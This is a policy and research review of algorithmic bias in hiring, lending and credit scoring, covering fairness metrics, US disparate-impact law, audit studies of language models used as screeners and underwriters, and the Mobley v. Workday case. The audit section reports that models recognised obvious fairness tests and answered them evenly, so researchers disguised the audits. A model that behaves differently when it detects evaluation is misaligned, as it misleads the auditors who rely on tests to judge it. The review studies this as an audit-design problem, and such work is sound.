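# Remedies for Algorithmic Bias in Deployed Systems: Policy Recommendations and Fairness Engineering

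## How automated decisions come to treat groups unequally

Algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage that an automated system imposes on the members of one group when no relevant difference between the groups justifies it. This definition follows *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, a Brookings Institution policy paper. Anyone with the data can measure the disadvantage, but deciding whether a relevant difference justifies it takes judgment, and people who accept the same numbers often disagree. The term "disparity" refers only to the measured part, a difference in outcomes or errors between groups, regardless of its cause or legality.

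Much of the debate concerns software that employers use to screen résumés, lenders use to approve loans, and health systems use to pick patients for extra help. The groups in question usually share a protected attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability. The law restricts unequal treatment based on these attributes.

### From records to a decision

A developer starts with records of past cases, which contain facts about each person and what happened afterwards. The developer picks one recorded outcome as the target variable, the quantity the model will predict, and fits a model that estimates it from the other facts. The model then calculates a score for each new applicant from the same kinds of facts. To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold, and only applicants who score above it get the loan or the interview.

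Credit scores show how much choice goes into those steps. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, examined 301,536 scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. A person counted as a defaulter if they failed to pay a debt on at least one account for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly set the cutoff for prime-rate loans at 620, which corresponded to an 18% rate of default on at least one account, though the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. A lender who uses that cutoff and counts default on any account as failure is in effect treating one loan to a defaulter as about four and a half times as bad as refusing one person who would have paid. A higher cutoff lets through fewer defaulters but refuses more people who would have paid, and the data do not determine how to weigh one mistake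 against the other.

### Where bias enters

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained this process step by step to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. They accepted that an employer could hide deliberate prejudice behind a well-chosen variable, but they thought this a minor worry. Discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way of hiding it. Employers are more likely to discriminate this way without meaning to.

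Unequal treatment can begin with the choice of target variable. Personnel files might hold sales figures, length of service or a manager's ratings, but no direct record of who was a "good" employee. A model that predicts one of these measures will rank applicants differently from a model that predicts another. Any of them may disadvantage one group more than others, sometimes without anyone noticing at the time. Barocas and Selbst concluded that an employer can avoid these effects only if it estimates them at the outset.

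A model trained to predict past human decisions reproduces the prejudice in them. If a firm has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model that fits the firm's past hiring may mark such degrees down. If managers underrated disabled staff who performed as well as their colleagues, a model trained on those ratings has no other evidence with which to correct them. Amazon's engineers built a recruiting tool from ten years of résumés, most of them from white men. According to Brookings, the software penalized résumés that contained the word "women's", and Amazon dropped it. Such records are hard to correct because nobody knows whom an unprejudiced firm would have hired. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) observes that there is often no obvious way to rid old data of the effects of past discrimination.

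A model can also judge one group less accurately because the data contain less information about it. Suppose a few older employees excel at a job but have different credentials from the many younger employees who excel. A model fitted to the whole workforce will learn to associate the younger group's credentials with success and pass over older applicants who would have done well. Coarse data has a similar effect. A recruiter who relies on the university's name will miss able people from groups that seldom attend famous universities, and finding out more about those people costs money. Hardt and colleagues found that the credit scores separated payers from defaulters less accurately in minority groups than among white borrowers, and that at a single cutoff, Black borrowers who would not have defaulted qualified much less often than their white or Asian counterparts.

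Deleting race and sex from the inputs does not work well, because other inputs can act as proxies, carrying information about a protected attribute without naming it. Ordinary records are full of proxies. ZIP codes, for example, track race wherever neighborhoods are segregated. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but left it out because of what it can reveal about race. Other firms went on using it. Leaving out one such variable may achieve little, since Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a system without the intuitive proxies will use less intuitive ones. Barocas and Selbst admitted that they knew of no clear point at which a variable tracks a group too closely to use, or matters enough to the job to keep anyway.

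Leaving a protected attribute such as sex out of a model can hurt the group the omission is meant to protect. Brookings cites research on reoffending scores for criminal defendants that found women in many jurisdictions reoffend less often than men with comparable risk factors. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, and a judge who relies on it may detain women who are less likely to reoffend than men who are released.

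How people use a system's output can also lead to unequal treatment. Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024), in *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, distinguish bias in the data and in a system's design from bias that emerges in the organization around it, for instance when staff apply a model under conditions that nobody tested. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of reoffending scores, notes that some courts use a high score to justify a stricter penalty, while other programs use it to direct help toward the people most likely to reoffend. The same gap in false alarms between Black and white defendants is therefore a burden in one setting and arguably a benefit in the other. Use can also feed back into the data. If a lender's advertising system shows some people mostly high-interest credit cards, they click on those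 offers, and the system then shows them more. It may never gather evidence that they would have preferred cheaper credit.

### Disparity, error and unlawful discrimination

A disparity between groups can arise without any error, and neither a disparity nor an error is automatically illegal. Group statistics alone cannot always reveal how a disparity arose, as Hardt and colleagues showed with two hypothetical lenders. The first scores applicants on their financial record and a trait such as the language spoken at home, which signals ethnicity but otherwise carries no information about repayment. The second uses only income, which determines repayment and differs between groups. Many people would call the first lender's method profiling but would hesitate to say the same of the second's. Yet the two scores can produce exactly the same joint pattern of group, score and repayment, so no test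 that uses only those quantities can distinguish the lenders. Telling them apart requires looking inside the model and making assumptions about what causes what.

US law allows two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact is the use of a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group more without sufficient justification, and the plaintiff need not prove intent. Disparate impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for moves into better jobs, which shut out most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court held that a practice that excludes Black workers and cannot be shown to relate to job performance is unlawful, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

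A disparate-impact case over hiring runs in three steps, which Manasturean, in *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, sets out with the party who must prove each:

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific, neutral-looking practice and shows that it has a statistically significant effect on a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
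3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that meets the same business need with less disparate impact, if the employer refused to adopt it.

A lawsuit by Derek Mobley is now testing the disparate-impact doctrine on automated screening. Mobley sued Workday for age discrimination after sending more than 150 applications through its hiring platform without success. The judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim go forward.

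Predictive models are hardest to challenge at the business-necessity step. Barocas and Selbst sorted the problem cases into models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". An employer will struggle to defend a model that misjudges a group because of bad data, but can more easily defend one that accurately predicts a legitimate, job-related quality, even if that quality is unevenly distributed because of past exclusion. Employers usually prove job-relatedness by showing a statistical correlation with performance, which is what these models are designed to find. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, has more confidence in the doctrine. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows argues that the long-standing test for screening devices, whether they measure what the job requires, also suits résumé scorers, but adds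 that the Trump administration is attacking this part of the law.

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. Agencies also usually look at the hiring process as a whole first, so an employer whose screening software fails the rule may escape scrutiny if later stages even out the overall selection rates. Under the guidelines, employers should also choose the procedure with less adverse impact when the options are about equally valid, and should look for such alternatives as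 part of any validity study.

The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's regulatory agenda projected final action on the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, with effect in January 2027. Rescission would not repeal the three-step test. The test's business-necessity standard is in the Civil Rights Act itself, as the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* explains in an earlier case about a cutoff score.

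### One lender, two groups

To illustrate the competing measures, suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 800 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 600 would. The base rate, which is the share of a group that truly has the outcome the model predicts, is therefore 80% for A and 60% for B. The lender approves 800 applicants from A and 600 from B, and makes some mistakes in both groups.

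| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Approved | 800 | 600 |
| Approved, and would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, but would default | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, but would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |
| True-positive rate: approvals among those who would repay | 720 / 800 = 90% | 540 / 600 = 90% |
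| False-positive rate: approvals among those who would default | 80 / 200 = 40% | 60 / 400 = 15% |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 720 / 800 = 90% | 540 / 600 = 90% |

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. This lender doesn't meet it, because it approves 80% of applicants in A and 60% in B. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, though that rule covers employment and is only a yardstick for loans. To reach 0.8 without changing its decisions in A, the lender would have to approve at least 640 people in B.

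Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. People who would repay have a 90% chance of getting a loan in both group A and group B, which satisfies the weaker condition that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. Equalized odds is not met, because people who would default get loans 40% of the time in A and 15% of the time in B. This difference does not clearly favor either group, since future defaulters in A get loans more easily, but a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal.

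Predictive parity means that the same share of selected people in each group actually has the predicted outcome. The lender meets this standard because 90% of approved borrowers in each group repay.

So the lender can truthfully claim that it treats reliable payers equally and that an approval predicts repayment equally well in both groups, while a critic can truthfully reply that B's applicants get a quarter fewer loans. The conflict does not depend on the invented numbers. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect score with predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

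A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 800 people in A and the 600 in B who will repay, and the approval ratio would still be 0.75. Hardt and colleagues use this kind of case to object that demographic parity rules out even a flawless predictor whenever base rates differ. They add that a lender could meet the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as it approved the same percentage of each. The reply is that if B's applicants repay less often because past discrimination left them with lower wages or more expensive credit, a perfectly accurate lender passes that disadvantage on. A real lender would also never see the whole table, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

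There are five main views about what to do with a gap like this one. Some reformers would require whoever builds or uses the system to run a bias audit, which tests its outcomes by group, to disclose the results, and to provide human oversight, so that a person can review, change or reject an output. Many fairness researchers would have developers impose a fairness constraint, a mathematical condition on group outcomes, before, during or after training. Others note that many models can be about equally accurate but treat groups or individuals differently, which is called model multiplicity, and would require the lender to search among them for a less discriminatory one. A fourth group blames the target variable, which is what the model predicts, and would change it or, for some decisions, stop using predictions. Opponents of all these adjustments would hold every applicant to the same standard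 and leave group outcomes uncorrected.

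## Evidence of bias in hiring systems

Researchers have long measured bias in hiring by sending employers pairs of fictitious applications with matching qualifications but different names, then counting the replies. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest US experiment of this kind. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Each job received four pairs, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants.

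The worst fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average because some firms favored men and others favored women. Applicants whose graduation dates implied that they were over 40 had a contact rate 0.6 percentage points lower than younger applicants. Some of these employers probably used screening software, but the gaps varied little between the outside companies that run employers' hiring websites. Kline and colleagues therefore doubted that algorithms explained the differences between firms.

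Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, an internal project, is a standard example of software that learned an employer's past preferences. Employers can now screen résumés with general-purpose language models, and researchers can test the same models with fake applications.

### Name swaps with language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the experiment to 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real US job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether they had a Black or a White name. The researchers instructed the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate per prompt, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to offer a phone screen. A second test compared 48,048 pairs of men and women on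 13 of the models.

| Model | Race gap, in points (+ favors White names) | Gender gap, in points (+ favors men) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03† |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
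| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

† The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

A gap can come only from pairs in which one candidate gets a yes and the other a no. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 such pairs, favoring the White-named candidate in 953 and the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. Gao and colleagues compare this with a human gap of 1.6 points, a figure they cite from Kline and colleagues' experiment that adjusts for employer and occupation.

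GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favored White names or men. Nine of the 13 later models favored Black names, although two of those results (Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast) are no longer significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women, although Gemma's result also fails the stricter threshold.

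Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' later training overcorrected the older bias before models moved toward neutrality. They did not test that explanation, and only one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, represents the older generation. It also accepted an unusually high 91% of candidates, so its gap reduced callbacks for Black-named applicants by only about 2%, compared with 9% in the human experiment. The later results are more reliable because they cover eight developers. They should not reassure an employer who wants equal treatment, since a model that prefers Black or female names also treats people differently because of a protected attribute.

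Whether such gaps appear may depend on how researchers ask models to judge applicants. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. Names were the only difference between matched applications.

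Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the flip. They had planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and of women with men, across three sectors and three formats. None remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black-named candidates received a yes 0.2 percentage points less often than White-named ones, on a base of 56%, and the difference was within the margin of error. Ratings slightly favored Black-named candidates, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale.

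How reassuring this is depends on how small a bias the test could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one in the charity study, but their ranking tests for lending and triage were too imprecise to do the same.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models usually recognize an obvious audit. When four applications differed only in the race suggested by the name, the models ranked them as equal every time. They described 89% of these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias when asked in a separate session what the request was for. But they also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and were just as likely to call those sets fairness tests. A tie between otherwise identical applications is therefore weak evidence of how a model would rank real people. To disguise the audit, the researchers mixed strong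 and weak applications and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and every place in the list. The models described only 2% of these comparisons as fairness tests.

In the disguised comparisons, list position mattered about as much as any demographic trait. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data were too noisy to establish that position mattered more. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) got a similar result in *Can AI Judge You?*, which tested four models on 210 résumés. They found little or no bias by name, including Indian surnames associated with protected castes, but the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model chose.

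An audit's design can also create the appearance of bias. In a side test with a reworded rating instruction, Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black-named candidates seemed to score about 0.4 points lower than White-named ones. But the test's schedule had happened to assign Black names to weaker applications, and the difference nearly disappeared when they compared the same applications. An employer who buys an audit would need to check for this kind of mistake before acting on the result.

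### What name swaps miss

A name signals race and sex, and to some extent social class, but carries little information about many other traits that employers discriminate on. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in a pair the same age and work history, so their test could not detect a preference for younger applicants or a penalty for a career gap.

The evidence on other traits is scattered. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites one experiment in which disability-related awards lowered GPT-4's ranking of an otherwise identical résumé, and another in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. It also cites a review of experiments on human employers from 2005 to 2020, which found discrimination against disabled and older candidates to be at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. An audit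 that only swaps the names on résumés would miss discrimination based on disability or age.

Adding realistic context to hiring prompts can produce larger gaps between groups. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that did this and found differences of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favor of Black and female candidates. The small gaps found with bare prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how a working system behaves.

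The direction of bias can also change with the type of decision. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Besides names, they added titles, pronouns, memberships and typically gendered descriptions, such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. Five models, most of them now old, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

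Part of that gap came from the descriptions. Keita and colleagues gave both sexes the same descriptions on 300 résumés. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one in the senior role.

GPT-4o-mini was tested in both experiments. It offered women more callbacks in Gao and colleagues' test, but in the salary experiment, acting as a recruiter, it estimated men's salaries $899 higher. The résumés and cues differed, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they fit a pattern found in older models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 era and found that they were more likely to hire women but generally recommended paying them less. An audit of interview decisions alone would miss the difference in pay.

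### Evidence from a commercial screening tool

All these experiments used invented or adapted applications, and none tested the products that vendors sell to employers. Vendors rarely share data on real applicants. The main exception is pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. It trained a model for each client on the gameplay of at least 50 current employees, then recommended applicants who played like them.

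*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the vendor pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But US guidelines assess selection job by job, and pooled figures can hide large gaps. For example, if a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates for men and women could still match.

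Bommasani and colleagues tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if the selection ratio fell below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By that standard, 10.62% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% against Asian applicants. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models at the affected positions had recommended each group at the same rate as the most favored group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

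This happened even though the games contained no names or résumés and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to have auditors pool a vendor's data across employers, which would hide this kind of gap.

When many employers use the same vendor, this also concentrates rejections on the same people. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect applications to several employers. In Kline and colleagues' data, by contrast, repeated rejections were about as common as would be expected from independent decisions.

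These are the best data available on a deployed tool, but they are limited. More than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues could not check whether the games predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, so they could not say whether any employer had broken the law. Résumé-screening software may behave differently. According to Stanford (2026), the researchers do not yet know why the tools were biased, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data.

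### Mobley v. Workday

People who sue a vendor also have trouble getting such data. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Three other applicants have since joined as named plaintiffs, and the case now includes a sex discrimination claim. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and rates the match from strong to low. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Workday disputes this and says that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

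The court's early rulings concerned whether a software company can be held liable for hiring decisions. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the judge ruled in July 2024 that the plaintiffs could sue Workday as an agent of the employers. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40 has made that decision itself, but the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools reject and recommend applicants.

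In May 2025 the court in the Workday case gave preliminary approval to a nationwide age discrimination collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can choose to join. It covers only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features, and excludes those who failed an employer's criteria. More than 15,000 people have joined.

The plaintiffs then asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data, which could help settle the question. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused both requests, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood recount in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning in a fact sheet that it tests for bias.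 The applicant data belonged to the employers, and in July the court again declined to order Workday to produce it.

Maatman and colleagues, who practice at a law firm, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. A vendor that follows this advice could test its product thoroughly without applicants, employers or researchers ever seeing the results.

The plaintiffs did better on June 22, 2026, when Judge Rita Lin let their claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. They allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin held that the state's law can cover such conduct even when the applicant lives elsewhere. She also allowed a disability claim alleging that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave as a proxy for illness. If the algorithms do penalize career gaps in this way, the name-swap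 experiments could not have detected it.

In September the plaintiffs asked to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

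That last comparison is weak evidence either way. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and made about 27 million offers. Most applications would not lead to an offer with or without the AI, so the useful comparison is of rejection rates by group, which requires the applicant data that Workday did not have to produce. Lin will hear both motions, which concern who may sue together, on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

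## Evidence of bias in lending and health care

Mortgage researchers have the kind of applicant data that the Workday plaintiffs could not get. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most US lenders to report mortgage applications to the government. The records now include applicants' race, income and debts, and the reasons for denials. The public version omits credit scores, and this omission greatly affects how much discrimination the data seem to show.

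### Who gets a mortgage

*The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) examined more than 30 million mortgage applications to buy a home between 2018 and 2024. Lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of White applicants. Among applicants to the same lender with similar recorded finances, the gap was still 7.8 percentage points. García and Garriga caution that some of the remaining gap probably reflects differences in credit scores, savings and job stability, which the public data do not include.

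Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, had access to the confidential data, including credit scores, for nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. They could also compare human decisions with software recommendations. Lenders run most mortgage applications through automated underwriting software from a government-backed institution, such as Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders. The software, which is not allowed to use race or neighborhood, predicts the risk of default and recommends whether to approve the loan. A human underwriter makes the final decision and can overrule the recommendation.

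The gap in denial rates shrank as the researchers compared applicants who were more alike:

| Applicants compared | Black–White gap, in points | Hispanic–White gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 | 3.1 |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Same recommendation, and similar credit score, debts, income, loan, lender and location | 2 | 1 |

If lenders had followed the underwriting software's recommendations exactly, Black applicants' denial rate would still have been about 9 percentage points higher than White applicants'. Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average, and they had lower incomes and larger debts relative to income.

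Unequal treatment by underwriters could account for the last 2 points. Among similar applicants, lenders were more likely to overrule an approval when the applicant belonged to a minority, and more likely to overrule a rejection when the applicant was White. But Bhutta and colleagues doubt that discrimination explains the whole 2 points. The software also recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often than against White applicants who looked the same in the data. Since it could not use race, it was presumably responding to risks missing from the data, such as low savings. The lenders with the loosest standards also had almost no unexplained gap, which fits this explanation. The software found almost no such risk among Hispanic and Asian applicants, so it does little to explain their remaining gaps of 1 and 1.4 points.

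A comparable study of lending in the early 1990s had found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the decline to better compliance with fair-lending law. As in hiring, though, the gap varies between firms. At least ten of the 100 largest lenders had unexplained gaps of 4 points or more.

Many lenders also apply stricter standards than the software, even though the government bears most of the loss if these borrowers default. Stricter standards that exclude more minority applicants could amount to disparate impact if they did not reduce defaults, but the stricter lenders' loans generally performed better in the study.

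### What borrowers pay

Borrowers may pay different interest rates even after they are approved for a loan. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared rates on mortgages that government-backed institutions had bought or insured. Those institutions carry most of the default risk, so lenders have little reason to charge equally risky borrowers different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more, particularly in neighborhoods with many minority residents. The higher rates cost them over $450 million a year in total.

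Fintech lenders, which handle applications largely online, had similar gaps on loans backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, their gaps were smaller in 2009–2015, and smaller again for refinancing in 2018–2019. Taking loan officers out of the process therefore did not reliably remove the gaps. Software that charges more where borrowers compare fewer offers could produce such gaps even if no employee is prejudiced.

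Borrowers can lower a mortgage's interest rate by paying "discount points" up front, so the rate is only part of the price. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) found that minority and White borrowers faced identical menus of rates and points. Minority borrowers tended to end up with higher rates and fewer points, perhaps because they had less cash or different preferences, and the two differences offset each other. Total fees did not differ by race or ethnicity.

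Bhutta and colleagues reexamined the question using 2018 and 2019 data and found unexplained interest rate gaps of 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers. On a $200,000 loan, that is $1 to $2 a month, plus $40 to $80 in unexplained upfront fees. Such small gaps can add up to a large sum across a national market, so the low cost per loan and the high total in Bartlett and colleagues' study are less contradictory than they seem. The main disagreement is about whether lower upfront payments compensate minority borrowers for their higher rates.

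### More flexible models and thinner files

A more accurate lending model may not treat groups more equally. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage data to predict default with traditional methods and with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between groups and within them.

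A flexible model could widen racial gaps by picking up relationships that a simpler one misses, for instance that a large loan is much riskier for someone with an irregular income, or by inferring race from a combination of other inputs. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider gaps mainly to the first mechanism, so a lender that only searched its model for proxies for race would miss most of the effect. Bhutta and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that better prediction could slightly narrow the gap in denials. The same model might therefore make approvals more equal while widening the gap in prices.

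The data may limit what any model can do. Hardt and colleagues found that credit scores from 2003 were less accurate for minority groups. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked for the cause in the credit reports of 50 million people. They tested how well a widely used score predicted default after a mortgage application. For rejected applicants, who had no mortgage to default on, they used repayment of other debts, such as car loans. The score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants and 9% less accurate for low-income applicants, on a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from payers.

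Blattner and Nelson tried to close the accuracy gap between groups by training a separate model for each group and by giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training. Neither fix narrowed the gap much, even with machine learning and hundreds of facts from each credit report. About half of the gap came from what the files contained, since some people had few loans, short histories, only one type of account or past defaults.

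A less accurate credit score can hurt reliable borrowers even if it is right on average. Lenders give less weight to a score they know is unreliable, which makes it harder for a reliable borrower with little credit history to stand out. To estimate this harm, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the applicants at the edge of approval were. They relied on the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well they serve local communities. Borrowers who get loans only in those periods would normally be rejected, so their risk helps show how well lenders' usual screening works.

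In the resulting model of the mortgage market, equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whose true risk did not justify rejection. The simulation holds everything else about the market constant, so the real gain could differ. The gain could also grow over time, since people who cannot borrow now will have no repayment record to show later. Fannie Mae has since added rent payments to the information its software considers, which could help tenants who have rarely borrowed.

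### Language models as underwriters

Fannie Mae's software considers a fixed list of risk factors, but a general-purpose language model may react to anything in an application. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang ran the first experiment testing such models as mortgage underwriters, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. They varied the applicant's race and credit score in real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. The researchers reported that instructing the models to avoid bias eliminated the disparities.

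Instructing models to avoid bias looks less dependable as a remedy in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), which tested four small open models. It matched applications from mostly minority neighborhoods with financially identical ones from White neighborhoods. Three models denied the minority-neighborhood applications significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The instructions did not consistently narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

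The instructions also widened the gap in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason for a denial. An applicant who is told their debts are too high can correct an error or pay something off, but "Other" gives them no way to respond. The models' reasons matched those of real lenders poorly, and often slightly worse for the minority-neighborhood versions. *Hidden in the Reasons* therefore recommends that audits examine reasons for denial as well as approval rates.

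The four models are older and smaller than those in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, which found no significant racial differences in lending decisions. The audits also used different cues, with neighborhoods in one and names in the other.

A model may still use race internally even when its decisions are equal. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same credit score, income and loan terms, one with a Black name and the other with a White name. It reports that the models made fair decisions but had biased internal workings. A lender that retrains such a model or rewords its instructions has reason to test it again.

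### A state case against a student lender

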